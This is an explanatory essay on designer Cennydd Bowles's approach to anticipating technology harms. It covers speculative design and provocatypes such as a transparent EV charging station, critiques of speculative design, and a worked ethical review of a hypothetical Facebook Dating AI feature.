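# Cennydd Bowles on ethical foresight and speculative design for anticipating technology harms

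## Why does Bowles think the harms of technology can be foreseen?

Cennydd Bowles is a British designer who writes, teaches and advises companies on the ethics of technology. He wrote *Future Ethics* (2018), a guide to the subject for people who build digital products, and he argues that technology companies could have foreseen many of their worst mistakes. Companies tend to call those mistakes unintended consequences. Bowles agrees that they were unintended but doesn't think this clears anyone of blame, because a company that looked for the harm might have found it in advance.

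Bowles formed this view at Twitter, which he joined in 2012 and where he managed design for the UK office. He told All Tech Is Human, in *Cennydd Bowles on the Ethical Responsibility of Designers*, that the industry at the time saw technology as a triumph of the Arab Spring, the uprisings against Arab governments that began in late 2010. Then came Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the video-game industry, run largely on Twitter in 2014 and 2015. Bowles concluded that the company was failing its most vulnerable users. He left in 2015 and moved into technology ethics.

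By 2022 Bowles was managing director of his own studio, NowNext, a principal technology adviser at the Information Commissioner's Office (the UK's data protection regulator) and a student of practical ethics at Oxford, according to AIGA, the American professional association for design. In 2024 he spent a semester at Elon University in North Carolina on a Fulbright award from the US government's academic exchange programme. He taught a course on ethics in interactive media and researched "anticipatory ethics", or how technology teams can head off the social and ethical effects of what they make. He planned to draw on futures thinking, safety engineering and moral philosophy, and to turn the research into a book called *What Could Go Wrong?*, according to the US-UK Fulbright Commission's profile, *Cennydd Bowles*. He later wrote on his blog that preparing the course almost from scratch had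 left him less time for research.

### What "unintended" leaves open

An unintended consequence is an effect of a product that its makers did not aim for, whether or not they could have foreseen it. Clinton Andrews, who studies how societies respond to new technology, gives an example in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* (2024). A doctor prescribes a painkiller that causes drowsiness and warns the patient not to drive. The doctor doesn't want the drowsiness but expects it. At the other extreme, nobody alive at the time could have discovered the effect. Bowles has in mind the large group of harms in between, which somebody could have discovered but nobody looked for.

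Anticipation, or ethical foresight, means looking for a technology's possible harms and judging them before they happen. It relies on moral imagination, the ability to picture what an action might lead to and whom it would help or hurt. Bowles finds moral imagination too abstract to use unaided, so he has teams build a "provocatype", a prototype meant to start an argument about consequences. He also borrows futures methods, which are systematic ways of using present evidence to describe several possible futures without claiming to predict which one will happen.

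People have long confused "unintended" with "unforeseen". Parvin and Pollock (2020), in *Unintended by Design*, trace the confusion to the reception of a 1936 paper by the sociologist Robert Merton. Merton wrote about "unanticipated" consequences and attributed them to ignorance, error, and what he called "the imperious immediacy of interest", where people want the immediate result so much that they never consider the rest. Later writers used "unintended" as if it were a synonym. Parvin and Pollock show the harm this does with a scene composed from their own encounters. An enthusiast for smart cities praises a traffic system that clears the road for ambulances. A colleague raises mass surveillance, hacking, and the long wait the patient will still face at the hospital. The enthusiast replies that there are always unintended consequences, and the conversation ends, even though the consequences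 she listed were foreseen.

### From neutral tools to negligence

Bowles set out most of his reasoning in a conference talk, *Future Ethics with Cennydd Bowles at SustainableUX* (2019). He starts by rejecting the idea that technology is a neutral tool that people use well or badly, because things change what people can do and how they do it. He grants some truth to the saying that guns don't kill people, but argues that a person holding a gun is a new kind of actor with new powers, and that the gun's maker helped create that actor.

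Bowles then turns to design in general. Someone who designs razor wire has taken the position that a right to private property justifies injuring trespassers, whether or not the designer ever thinks about it. Most products are less contentious, but every design is still a proposal about how people should deal with an object, and therefore with each other, and choosing it means discarding thousands of alternatives. On this view, designers already make claims about the future as an ordinary part of their job, and thinking about harm is an extension of that work.

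None of this shows that harms are foreseeable, since a product might change people's lives in ways nobody could have guessed. Bowles needs a separate premise for that, and he states flatly that a consequence can be unintended without being unforeseeable. The business magazine Worth (2018) reported that Paula Goldman of the investment firm Omidyar Network was promoting the same idea to product developers and computer science teachers.

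His best example is Airbnb. By the usual standards of user-centred design, he says, the service works very well, but only for people with a spare property and people who want to rent one. Their neighbours get new strangers next door every few days and rising rents. Designers overlooked the neighbours because they were following a method that focused on users. Bowles would have teams list everyone a product can affect as well as everyone who can affect the product, which would have included the neighbours from the start. His diagnosis is plausible, though he offered it once the harms were already well known, and listing the people affected isn't enough to predict how badly each of them will fare.

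Bowles refined his argument in reply to *Tech Leaders Can Do More to Avoid Unintended Consequences*, which Rachel Botsman, a writer on trust, published in WIRED on 24 May 2022. Founders had often told Botsman that they couldn't imagine the negative effects their ideas would have at scale. Her main source was Aza Raskin, who invented the infinite scroll in 2006 and later calculated that it wasted the equivalent of more than a million human lifetimes every day. In one paragraph, she used "unconsidered", "unintended" and "unanticipated" interchangeably to describe consequences.

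Bowles thought it made a great deal of difference. In *From unintended to unconsidered*, an undated post that must be later than the article, he adopted "unconsidered" as the honest label because most technology companies "haven't even tried" to anticipate their social effects. He also found the excuse of scale odd, since teams readily imagine millions of users when asking whether their servers will cope but dismiss the question of who might get hurt.

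The comparison with server load is imperfect, because load is a single quantity that engineers can measure, and they understand how it rises with use. Nobody has a similar formula for how a Like button affects a teenager's self-esteem. But an engineer who orders servers for a hundred million users has already imagined having that many, so a founder can still claim that the effects were hard to work out, but not that the scale was unimaginable.

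NAB Amplify, a broadcasting trade site, summarised Raskin's three remedies. Open-source licences would carry a kind of Hippocratic oath, and a developer who broke it would lose the right to use the code. Legal liability would grow with the number of users, so a product with fewer than 10,000 would face lighter rules than one with more users than a country has people. Start-ups would also set up a red team, independent of the board and investors, to name the ways a product could do harm. Bowles saw some merit in the licences and the sliding liability, but he thought the simplest proposal, that companies should try to anticipate harm at all, was the most important. He had less patience for stories about repentant inventors, which he thought suggest we should forgive technologists for failing to look for harms.

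This is why Bowles said in the 2019 talk that the industry's mistakes involved plenty of negligence but no malice. Andrews notes that negligence in American law is the breach of a duty of care. Bowles's accusation is moral, but it also requires a duty, and a fair chance that looking for harms would have revealed some. He takes the duty to be broad. He told a journalist for Link (2020), *Ethical UX Design Fosters Inclusivity*, that it covers people who never use the product, and compared it to tobacco firms' liability for passive smoking. He also told All Tech Is Human that it falls on whichever company is closest to the user, however many other firms supply the underlying hardware and code.

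Parvin and Pollock cite the policy analyst Frank de Zwart, who argued in 2015 that policy makers often know their actions may cause harm and go ahead anyway. They think the same is true of technology designers. In such cases, "unconsidered" is too kind a word, because the company considered the harm and accepted it, and better foresight would not have changed its decision.

### The cobras and the bridges

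Bowles opened the talk with two stories that many technology writers tell. In the first, the British in colonial India offer a bounty on cobras, and people breed cobras to collect it. When officials cancel the scheme, the breeders release their now worthless snakes, leaving more cobras in the wild than before. The evidence for this story is thin. Historic UK's *The Cobra Effect* calls it an "anecdotal, yet plausible story", and *The Cobra Effect Redesigned*, on the blog Unintended Consequences, refers to a "supposed" bounty.

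The other story comes from a 1980 essay by the philosopher Langdon Winner. Robert Moses, the planner who shaped much of twentieth-century New York, is said to have built the bridges over the Long Island parkways too low for buses to keep Black residents, who mostly had no cars, away from the beaches. Winner took this from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. The sociologist Bernward Joerges objected in 1999 that the parkways excluded buses and commercial traffic whatever the height of the bridges.

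Bowles could drop both the cobra and bridge examples. The cobra example is unnecessary because people already accept that incentives sometimes backfire. The bridge example, even if every detail is true, shows a planner getting exactly what he wanted. That would support the claim that objects can be political, but it has no bearing on whether people can foresee effects they don't want. The razor wire example supports his point that technology isn't neutral just as well, and it doesn't depend on disputed history.

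### Can anyone predict effects at scale?

The main objection to Bowles is the one Botsman's founders gave, that nobody can know what a product will do once a large part of the world is using it. The philosopher David Collingridge described a similar problem in 1980, which he called the "dilemma of control". While a technology is young, people can change it easily but can't yet see its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is widely used and changing it is slow and expensive.

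Refrigerators show that some harms of technology are easier to foresee than others. Early models had latches, and children playing hide-and-seek climbed into abandoned ones and suffocated. Engineers replaced the latches only after a media outcry, according to USC Dornsife's *Erik van Der Vleuten talks about the unintended consequences of technology*. A team that had asked where old refrigerators end up, and who might climb inside, would have had a decent chance of anticipating these deaths. But even a conscientious team in 1930 could not have foreseen the damage that the cooling gas would do to the ozone layer. As Andrews recounts, General Motors' Frigidaire division developed chlorofluorocarbons between 1928 and 1930, before scientists had confirmed that a stratospheric ozone layer existed. The link between these chemicals and the layer's destruction came to light in 1974.

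Andrews observes that people have become good at predicting tomorrow's weather but remain bad at predicting tomorrow's share prices, and that social and political systems are harder to model than physical ones because researchers lack both good data and agreed theories. Much of what worries Bowles about social media seems similarly hard to predict.

He has conceded part of this himself. In the 2020 interview he said he was sure that Mark Zuckerberg, starting Facebook in 2004, didn't anticipate that state actors would one day use it to interfere in American democracy, and added, "We can't expect that he should have." That is hard to reconcile with a general charge of negligence, especially since he urged technologists in the same interview to look further ahead because consequences may take ten years to appear.

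The two positions are consistent if the duty to look for harms grows with the product. Bowles added that as these companies grew, they didn't take the issues seriously enough. In 2004 Facebook was a site for students and wasn't buying servers for a whole country. Once it was, it no longer had an excuse for not looking. Raskin's sliding scale of liability is based on much the same idea. In *Digital complicity* (2018), Joseph Reagle reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He says Facebook's executives were preoccupied with growth and never meant to build a platform for Russian propaganda, but that people can be complicit in a harm without being its main perpetrators.

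However, this reading makes anticipation a task that a company has to keep repeating, and it weakens any claim about what inventors should have known on the first day. It also shows that some of Bowles's strongest evidence is about harm that users were reporting, not about foresight. He told Link that Twitter had no block function for about a year, although women among its early users were already complaining of harassment. The company was made up largely of men who, Bowles suspects, didn't know what harassment felt like.

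Bowles has several replies to the objection. One is that it demands certainty, which foresight doesn't require. Bowles, Niederman and Van Slyke (2026), in *Futures Studies and IS*, the editorial to a journal issue on futures research and information systems, accept that "one cannot predict the future exactly" but maintain that good futures work still rests on empirical evidence. Andrews distinguishes prediction, which picks out the single most likely future, from foresight, which works through several plausible ones so that people can prepare for them. A team can see that a stalker could use its location feature without knowing that one will. This answers the demand for certainty, but it gives little indication of how many of the harms a team imagines will turn out to be real.

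Bowles also argues that finding some harms is better than not looking. That is hard to deny if looking takes few resources, but Andrews points out that waiting for evidence of harm, for all its faults, keeps society from using resources on concerns that turn out to be insignificant. Raskin would go much further than Bowles. He told Botsman that if a company can't work out what its technology will do at scale, that is a reason not to release it at scale.

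Finally, Bowles compares foresight to a muscle and says that teams which exercise it will catch more harms. He gives no figures, and there is some reason to doubt this. People generally get better at judging the future when they soon find out whether they were right, but a harm may take ten years to appear. As a quicker way to make up for the limits of a team's own imagination, he suggests asking people in vulnerable groups what they expect to go wrong.

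## How does a speculative prototype bring possible harms into view?

Bowles's main aid to moral imagination comes from speculative design, the practice of designing objects for imagined futures to provoke thought and debate, not to sell them. Eye's *Ethics in the age of data capitalism* (2019) credits the term to Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby, designers who taught at the Royal College of Art in London. Their book *Speculative Everything* (2013) began as a list in two columns. One described design as most people know it, which solves problems, provides answers and makes people buy things. The other described the work Dunne and Raby were doing, which looks for problems, asks questions and makes people think. They wanted this work to exist alongside ordinary design, not replace it.

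Dunne and Raby think that predicting the future of technology is pointless because such predictions have failed so often. They start with a what-if question and build a scenario around it, which has to be scientifically possible and reachable from today through a believable series of events. People can then argue about whether they would want to live in it. Dunne and Raby also hope that the exercise will reveal what might lead to undesirable futures early enough for people to limit it. They mention this hope in one sentence of their opening chapter, but it is nearly all Bowles wants from the practice.

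Bowles also wants commercial product teams to use speculative design on things they are about to sell. In the two-column list, by contrast, ordinary design serves industry and speculative design serves society. Dunne and Raby admire the radical architects of the 1960s and 1970s, and complain that design became so commercial in the 1980s that it lost its other roles.

### Why build anything?

Bowles offers the provocatype as a prompt for moral imagination. It is designed and built like any prototype, but Bowles said in his 2019 talk that it exists mostly as a research probe. *How to Build A Better Future*, UXPA Magazine's review of *Future Ethics*, explains that provocatypes aren't "good" design but get better reactions than a hypothetical discussion would.

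A plausible reason is that people can talk for an hour about giving priority to essential users without saying who those users are, but if they have to print the priority cards, somebody must decide who gets one.

The idea is older than Bowles's word for it. Preben Mogensen, a computer scientist at Aarhus University in Denmark, proposed "provotyping" in *Towards a Provotyping Approach in Systems Development* (1992). Mogensen wanted to know how developers could design a really new computer system that people could still use in their existing work. This is difficult because people take their tools and rules for granted. Ordinary prototypes don't solve the problem, because developers start polishing the details of the current version and stop questioning the premises behind it. Mogensen therefore wanted developers to provoke people by having them try out situations that would expose the hidden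 problems in their work. In *Challenging industry conceptions with provotypes*, Boer, Donovan and Buur later proposed the technique for industrial projects where research on users clashed with what the company's staff believed.

Bowles's provocatype exposes the consequences of something that doesn't exist yet, unlike Mogensen's provotype, which exposes problems in how people work now. Others have since blurred this distinction. In the University of Twente's workshop guide *Provotype*, participants use clay, cardboard or Lego to build an object from an imagined future and discuss how they would feel living with it. Even *A research method for a bright future*, a teaching guide that uses Bowles's word, says a provocatype probably differs little, if at all, from speculative design or design fiction.

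Bowles's contribution is to give an existing method a regular place in product development, when a team is generating ideas, and to use it to draw out the indirect effects of the team's work. Given Mogensen's worry about polishing, Bowles could also claim as an advantage that people have little reason to defend a provocatype, since nobody intends to ship it.

### The charging point

Bowles's main example is a public charging point for electric cars by Marcel Schouwenaar and Harm van Beek, who run the Dutch design agency The Incredible Machine. It combines two futures that Bowles considers quite likely, scarce energy and widespread electric cars. Home chargers are expensive and draw a lot of power, so many people would have to charge in the street, and something would have to decide who goes first.

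The device Bowles describes is about two metres high. At the bottom, a driver plugs in a charging cable, and a light shows the colour that the system has assigned to that car. Above the light are an identity card reader and then coloured knobs, which the driver turns to ask for a quick top-up or a full charge. A display at the top shows how the algorithm has shared out the power, with the present at the bottom and later times higher up. In Bowles's picture, the red and blue cars get a little each at first, then blue gets its turn, and green has to wait. The total power also varies over time.

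ElaadNL, the Dutch centre for smart charging, helped commission the device. Its project page, *Transparent Charging Station*, explains why the algorithm doesn't divide the power equally. One driver may need the car today and another not until tomorrow, so it makes sense to serve the urgent case first. But once programmers have included urgency, they can add any number of other factors. The charging point has one more, the status recorded on the driver's card.

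Schouwenaar and van Beek also made the cards. A doctor's card gives top priority and carries a warning to use it with discretion and a threat of punishment for unauthorised use. A card for someone on probation gives low priority and caps the amount of energy. Bowles concludes that such a system could encode and reinforce differences in social status.

The cards also reveal specific problems that an onlooker would miss if they saw only that some people waited longer than others, perhaps for good reasons. A doctor with a free afternoon could charge before a person on probation who is due at work. The wait would be an extra punishment that no court had imposed, and the person might lose their job because of it. The doctor's card would be worth borrowing or stealing, so somebody would have to police its use. Somebody would also have to decide which professions deserve priority. The Dutch Design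 Awards jury for the *Transparant Charging Station* entry asked whether a doctor should always have priority, but not an unemployed person.

### What the designers were trying to do

Bowles presents the device as an attempt to answer how scarce energy should be allocated. Schouwenaar told the design organisation Superbloom that his team had mistakenly spent weeks on roughly that question, designing ways for drivers to express urgency or vote on priorities. The team then decided that the real problem was that the public couldn't see how algorithms were making such decisions. The finished display therefore shows the next four hours of charging and keeps a record of what happened, so that a driver who feels cheated can film the replay and complain.

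According to CLICKNL's *Transparant Charging Station* (2019), a case study from the Dutch creative industry's innovation network, visitors to museums and fairs received the cards of different characters, who were a diplomat, a criminal, a privileged user and someone with a "Halt" penalty, a Dutch sanction for young offenders. The installation also displayed every user's personal data, because the designers wanted people to ask where the limit should be. Schouwenaar described the result as an "optimistic future with a dark edge".

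In the slides for his *Future Ethics* talk, Bowles tells designers to "create provocatypes to tease out unintended consequences". The charging point is limited evidence that this works, because The Incredible Machine deliberately put the inequality into the cards to give people something to object to. It usefully made a known worry vivid, but it didn't reveal a harm the team had missed.

A later, plainer version provides a little evidence about that. In *Tensions in transparent urban AI*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) worked with the agency and the city of Amsterdam on a cardboard replica of an ordinary charge point, with a tablet as a screen that listed the rules for setting the charging speed. At a fast-charging station, they asked nine drivers to charge their cars with it. Most drivers were indifferent to the automation, but many disliked the rule that gave shared cars priority.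 One Amsterdam resident, who complained that it was hard to find a free charger, said the rule felt like a further punishment.

The commissioners had foreseen this complaint. Their announcement of the first prototype, ElaadNL's *Eindhovense burgemeester onthult prototype van de Transparante Laadpaal op Smart City congres* (2017), includes a story about a driver called Bart. He returns from a meeting to find his car only partly charged. The display shows that a shared car arrived and took most of the current because council policy favours shared cars. Bart films the screen as evidence in case it happens again.

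The real drivers shared Bart's grievance but showed no interest in his remedy. The replica offered them a digital receipt, but none of the nine suggested using it to challenge a decision, and most said they would look for another charger. The project team had predicted what would annoy people much better than what they would do about it. Nine people are too few to generalise from, but the mismatch shows why a team should watch how people respond rather than rely on its own story.

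### A procedure, and a shortcut

Bowles teaches the method by example in his talk, but the example contains a procedure that other teams could follow:

1. Choose trends that already have evidence behind them, such as the spread of electric cars.
2. Combine them and look for a conflict. Electric cars would need no rationing if power were plentiful, and scarce power would cause no queues at public chargers if few people drove electric cars.
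3. Build the everyday object that would result, along with whatever people would need to use it. *A research method for a bright future* notes that manuals, adverts and protest signs can reveal as much about an imagined world as the main object does, and this was true of the cards.
4. Put the object in front of people whom the real thing would affect, and make it clear that they are looking at a fiction.
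5. Record what they argue about and who objects to what, including any consequences that the team hadn't thought of.

The team then has to judge which objections matter, and Bowles offers separate ethical tests for that.

In his slides for a 2021 talk, *Responsible Design in Reality*, Bowles recommended design fiction as "a shortcut to moral debate". Design fiction is a story or object presented as if it came from a possible future. The probation card is a good example because people who have never read moral philosophy can say within seconds what bothers them about it. The card is also far cheaper than a two-metre machine, and a team may not need an object at all. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) tests whether written stories can also help people see possible harms.

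A quick reaction to a prototype isn't a considered judgement. A well-made object can make an unlikely future feel imminent, and the designer has already chosen what people will be upset about. Giving doctors priority might be fair, even if the card makes people uncomfortable. Bowles also says in his slides that anticipation demands time and space, so he presumably wants a prototype to start the debate rather than settle it.

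### Revell's five problems

Tobias Revell, who has taught speculative design for years, criticised the whole field in a talk at a London meet-up on 19 February 2019. The University of the Arts London's research archive lists the talk as *5 Reasons Why Speculative Design Won't Save The World*, while the text is titled *Five Problems with Speculative Design*. Revell still considers the method a useful research tool and warns that the talk is full of generalisations.

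Revell's biggest complaint is that companies have adopted speculative design and removed the criticism, using it to make their existing ambitions look researched. This is a serious problem for Bowles, because a product team's provocatype is owned by the company whose product it is used to question. The charging point project gives Revell some support. When it moved towards a real service in Amsterdam, its planning documents called for a positive tone and "no algorithmic doom scenarios". Alfrink and colleagues add that the experts on the project never questioned the decision to use AI for charging. Testing with vulnerable groups wouldn't solve this problem, because the company would still choose what to ask and whether to act on the answers.

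Revell also says that the radical work of the 1960s was made for designers, that most people found it inaccessible, and that it had little effect on policy. He grants that more recent projects have done better. A provocatype that never left the studio would have the same fault. Bowles answers this problem well by telling teams to test provocatypes with people from vulnerable groups, who he thinks suffer many of technology's harms, and to bring activists from those communities into the studio before a product is released. For a probation card, the obvious people to ask are those on probation. The charging point only partly met Bowles's standard. It toured Europe and members of the public tried it, but the nine drivers in the later study were mostly highly educated.

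Defenders of speculative design often reply that its influence will gradually reach decision makers and students, but Revell considers this too slow. His objection applies less to a provocatype used inside a product team, because the people arguing about it are also designing the product, though they may lack the authority to change it.

Revell argues that speculative designers produce too many dystopias, but this is hardly a fault in a team whose task is to look for harm. Revell's more interesting criticism is that these dystopias tend to be cautionary tales about straying from the present idea of progress, so they leave the present unexamined. For example, the probation card looks shocking compared with an ordinary queue at a charger, but that queue already excludes everyone who can't afford an electric car. Alfrink and colleagues point out that people who don't drive one may still lose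 parking space to the chargers.

This connects with Revell's remaining objection, that speculative designers concentrate on the device between an individual and an organisation and ignore the larger system. Bowles can't easily dismiss it, because he makes much the same complaint about user-centred design. The charging point encourages people to ask who should be first in the queue, rather than whether a city should give so much of its power and street space to private cars. Bus passengers might well ask the second question, provided the team invites them to the test and lets them challenge the premise as well as the object.

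## How does he teach teams to find harms and judge them?

The best record of Bowles's teaching comes from his course at Elon, which started with products that had hurt people or treated them unfairly. In *American impressions*, he mentions the Ford Pinto (a 1970s car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear collision), Ring's doorbell cameras, and COMPAS (software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend). He then taught the main ethical theories, followed by persuasive technology, privacy, digital wellbeing and AI, and ended with practical methods for anticipating harms. He wanted students to practise ethical argument from the start, so the first three assignments were essays, including one on whether it is ever acceptable to knowingly release a biased algorithm.

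For the final project, worth 40% of the grade, each student chose an app, identified ethical concerns and recommended improvements. Bowles played a difficult colleague, asking why the company should bother when a competitor didn't, or whether it was enough to comply with regulation. He reports that most students made noticeable progress, and that one went from 2 to 9 out of 10 in six weeks. But most students picked Instagram or TikTok, whose problems are already well known, so the marks are better evidence of how well they argued than of whether they could spot a harm in advance.

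Much less is public about *What Could Go Wrong?*, the workshop Bowles gave at the design conference UX London on 28 June 2022 and again on 11 and 12 June 2025. The 2022 and 2025 programmes describe it in nearly identical words, as an introduction to techniques from strategic foresight, practical ethics and science fiction, but neither mentions a specific exercise.

An older workshop has a fuller outline. In *Practical Ethics for Tech Teams*, the software conference Agile Testing Days advertised six hours of debates, exercises and games for product managers, designers, engineers and leaders. Participants would learn to find harms to "hidden stakeholders" and to set business targets that also protect users. In *New workshop*, Bowles quotes delighted participants from the first run, which was for a private client, but he chose which comments to publish.

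In 2025, Bowles offered in-house teams training in the fundamentals, a review of a prototype, help starting a responsible AI programme, or a talk followed by short consultations. All Tech Is Human lists Microsoft, Google, IBM and Capital One among the organisations where he has spoken or led training, but doesn't say which he did at each.

Bowles describes one of these jobs in *Working with the RSPCA*. At the start of 2025 he was working with the British animal welfare charity, reviewing a new AI project for ethical risks and opportunities. He had also trained staff, asking them to discuss which issues mattered most in their own work. He hoped that a working group of employees would take over when he left, because he thinks good intentions don't spread through an organisation without policies and processes. He doesn't say what the AI project was or which risks he found, so readers can't tell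 from his account whether the review prevented any harm.

### A dating feature for the committee

The Elon course also included a group exercise called "Facebook Dating 2.0". Bowles posed as a product lead at Meta, Facebook's owner, and proposed a hypothetical AI feature that infers romantic interest. The students played a Meta ethics committee reviewing it. Bowles planted some obvious pitfalls in it and imitated how big technology companies talk about products. He thought the exercise went very well, with students building on each other's analyses.

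The premise is plausible. According to Meta's *Facebook Dating AI system*, the real Facebook Dating already predicts whom a user will like most and orders profiles accordingly, using information the person has added to or shared with Dating. After Bowles set the exercise, Meta also added a dating assistant, which it announced in *Facebook Dating Adds Features to Address Swipe Fatigue* (2025).

A concrete example makes Bowles's tools easier to understand. Suppose the feature studies how adults use Facebook and Messenger, including whom they message late at night and whose photos they keep going back to. When it infers that two people are attracted to each other, it notifies both. It is on by default for every adult, including those who never joined Dating. These details and the answers below are illustrative and don't come from Bowles's assignment or his students.

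### Whom could it hurt?

Bowles has teams begin by listing the people they might affect. Business textbooks usually tell managers to identify whoever can affect a project, such as colleagues, partners and regulators, whom Bowles calls "people in suits". He adds everyone the project can affect, such as neighbours of Airbnb rentals, who hear suitcases on the cobbles at four in the morning. Economists would call this noise an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a deal.

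In his 2021 slides, Bowles draws the list as a set of widening circles, with users in the middle, then non-users, then social goods, and finally other animals and the planet. Social goods can be quite abstract, and he suggests that a team at Facebook might explicitly protect democracy or the freedom of the press. He also compares the job to mixing sound, where an engineer listens and adjusts the levels, so he presumably doesn't expect every circle to get equal attention in every project.

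For the dating feature, the users are the two people who get the notification. The non-users include their spouses and children, and the colleagues who have to work beside them afterwards. One social good at stake is the assumption that a friendly message is only friendly. The outermost circle adds little here beyond the electricity needed to analyse so many conversations, though it would matter far more at the RSPCA.

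To work out how someone could deliberately harm the people on the list, Bowles has teams write a persona non grata. Designers often write personas, which are profiles of typical users and what they want, to help those users succeed. A persona non grata also describes a person's goals and motivations, but the person is a troll, hacker or harasser, and the team tries to make them fail.

A persona for the dating feature might be a man who keeps messaging a former colleague. She answers quickly and politely because she is afraid of provoking him. He wants proof that she secretly likes him, and the feature might well give it to him, because his constant visits to her profile and her prompt replies could look like mutual attraction. After writing this down, the team can make the feature ignore repeated one-sided visits and exclude any pair in which one person has ever muted or blocked the other.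 The team also learns that the data may not distinguish obsession from love, which is a problem for the whole idea.

At about this point a team could also build a provocatype, such as a mock notification on somebody's phone.

Much harm is unintended, however, and to find it Bowles recommends appointing a designated dissenter to challenge the team's assumptions when it reviews a design. He took the idea from Eric Meyer and Sara Wachter-Boettcher's book *Design for Real Life*. If a form asks for marital status, the dissenter might play someone going through a messy divorce who demands to know why the company wants this information. Bowles advises rotating the role because, if one person holds it for months, the team will find ways to work around them and they won't enjoy it much.

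In a review of the dating feature, the dissenter could play a man who hasn't told his family that he is gay. The notification lights up his phone during dinner, and his mother reads it. Facebook has told his family something he had decided not to tell them, even though nobody has misused anything and the inference may be correct.

### Four ways to judge a harm

Once a team has identified some plausible harms, it has to decide which of them should change the product. Bowles offers four questions for this, each tied to one of the main theories in modern ethics.

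**What if everyone did what I'm about to do?** Bowles takes this question from Immanuel Kant's deontology, the view that morality consists of duties. He applies it to a subscription that renews automatically unless the customer notices and switches the setting off. If every company used every deceptive design it could think of, people would stop trusting their devices. The question also counts against the dating feature, because if every messaging service, including the ones used at work, announced whom its users seemed to fancy, people would have to watch every word.

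This test has at least two weaknesses, and Bowles mentions none in his talk. Kant asked whether a person could consistently will that everybody act on the same principle, whereas Bowles asks whether the world would be better or worse if everybody did. That is a question about consequences, so his version is closer to utilitarianism than the label suggests. The answer also depends on how the team describes what it is doing. A product lead would surely describe it as "helping shy people find each other", which sounds fine as a universal rule.

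**Am I treating people as ends or as means?** This question also comes from Kant. Bowles contrasts seeing users as free individuals, whose goals matter at least as much as the team's, with seeing them as a way to hit targets. He thinks most designers should find the question easy, but that the answer blurs in large, data-driven companies as users gradually become experimental subjects. Strictly, Kant objected only to treating people *merely* as means, so a shop may still earn money from its customers. The dating feature fails even on this strict reading because, to produce more matches, it discloses the feelings of people who never asked for one.

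**Am I maximising happiness for the greatest number of people?** This question comes from utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effects on everyone's wellbeing. Bowles understands that it appeals to technology companies because it seems to offer a way to measure ethics. But he says nobody can calculate those effects for every decision, and he worries about the tyranny of the majority, in which 99% of a population could justify exiling the other 1%.

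Suppose the feature notifies 100,000 pairs. In 70,000 of them both people are delighted, most of the others are embarrassed for a day, and 50 people suffer something serious, such as violence from a partner who sees the message. The feature passes easily if we only count how many people benefit and how many are harmed. A careful utilitarian would also consider how badly each person suffers, since a beating matters far more than a pleasant date. They might still approve, because the feature delights 140,000 people.

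Bowles admits that he struggled to teach utilitarianism at Elon because he disagrees with its basic assumptions. He says that when he polls audiences, they tend to disapprove of it, which he blames on his own bias showing. A team he trains would do well to have someone else make the case for utilitarianism.

**Would I be happy for this to be a front-page story?** Bowles connects this question to virtue ethics, which is concerned with a person's character, and explains it as whether you would sign your name to the decision. He has since recommended much the same question under the name "Sunlight Test". He concedes that fear of embarrassment is a shaky basis for moral action. The answer also depends on which story the newspaper prints. Meta would be happy with a story about a couple who married after Facebook noticed that they were in love, but much less happy with one about the man at the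 dinner table. The test is therefore useful only if the team imagines a story about the worst case.

### When the tests disagree

The happiness test may approve the dating feature while the ends-or-means test rejects it. Counting how many tests the feature passes would be a mistake, because two of the four come from Kant and he would get twice the say of anybody else. Bowles doesn't intend the tests to be used as a vote. The web designer Brad Frost quotes a passage from *Future Ethics* in which Bowles calls ethical theories lenses rather than tools and says that you can't "simply crank the handle and see what results".

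Such disagreements arise even in trivial decisions. Paul Robert Lloyd, a friend of Bowles who read drafts of *Future Ethics*, had to choose between a free digital copy and a paperback that Amazon, which he boycotts, would print and deliver. In *Future Ethics by Cennydd Bowles*, Lloyd reasons that a utilitarian could take the paperback because he was more likely to read it, while a deontologist would take the digital copy, given what happens when everyone orders from Amazon. He took the paperback and decided that his willingness to say so publicly satisfied the virtue ethicist. He seems to have wanted the paperback all along, and a team that wants to ship a feature can just as easily pick a theory that permits it.

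When a team is deadlocked, Bowles suggests falling back on core values the company has agreed in advance. This only works if the values are specific enough to rule something out. "We bring people together" would favour the dating feature, while "We never reveal what someone hasn't chosen to share" would rule it out.

Before resorting to that, the team could look at why the tests give different answers. The happiness comes from pairs who are glad to know, while the ends-or-means objection is that nobody asked them first. So the team could limit the feature to people who have switched it on. When it inferred that one of them liked somebody, it would privately ask that person whether to go ahead, and it would tell the pair only if both had said yes.

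Two of Bowles's other design principles would help here. The first is to make hidden processes visible. He admires the Toyota Prius display that shows drivers where the car's energy is going, and would like home devices to show owners where their data is going and let them stop it. The second is that a product should sometimes make people slow down and think. For very sensitive data, he suggests making users write "I agree" by hand. The dating feature could show people which messages and clicks it would analyse, then ask them to agree in the same way.

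With this redesign, some shy people will never switch the feature on, and a utilitarian could fairly point out that they might miss out on a relationship. The product lead will also have fewer matches to report.

Bowles described an answer to that pressure in Mind the Product's *Spotify, crypto, and ethics* (2022). A company can replace or modify a harmful target, but he accepts that some targets are too important to the business to drop. For those, he trains companies to add a "mutually destructive metric", a second number that gets worse if the team cheats to improve the first. If a game company squeezes its players for money, for example, its app store rating should fall. Meta could pair the number of matches with the number of people who block their match or turn the feature off within a week.

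This is a good idea for harms to users, who can press a button when they're unhappy. It doesn't help a jealous husband's wife if she is too frightened to touch the settings, or a colleague who isn't on Facebook. Once the team starts measuring, it can easily overlook the people Bowles worked to get onto the list.

### Asking the people at risk

This is one reason the last stage of his process is research with people outside the team. Some of it is statistical, and Bowles mentions "fairness forensics", the AI researcher Kate Crawford's term for mathematical checks for skewed training data. Meta could check whether the dating data contains enough same-sex couples for the feature to work equally well for them. But no statistical check would reveal what happens at the dinner table, so Bowles also wants long conversations with varied participants, especially those from vulnerable groups. He says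 that someone with every cause to dissent makes the best designated dissenter.

Suppose Meta showed the redesigned feature to women who had left abusive partners. One of them might point out that her husband used to read her phone every night. He would have seen the private question about whether she liked a colleague, and her answer wouldn't have mattered. The team could have missed this while feeling satisfied that it had asked for consent. After hearing her account, the team might hide the prompts behind a separate password, or decide that inferring attraction is too dangerous even if the feature asks first.

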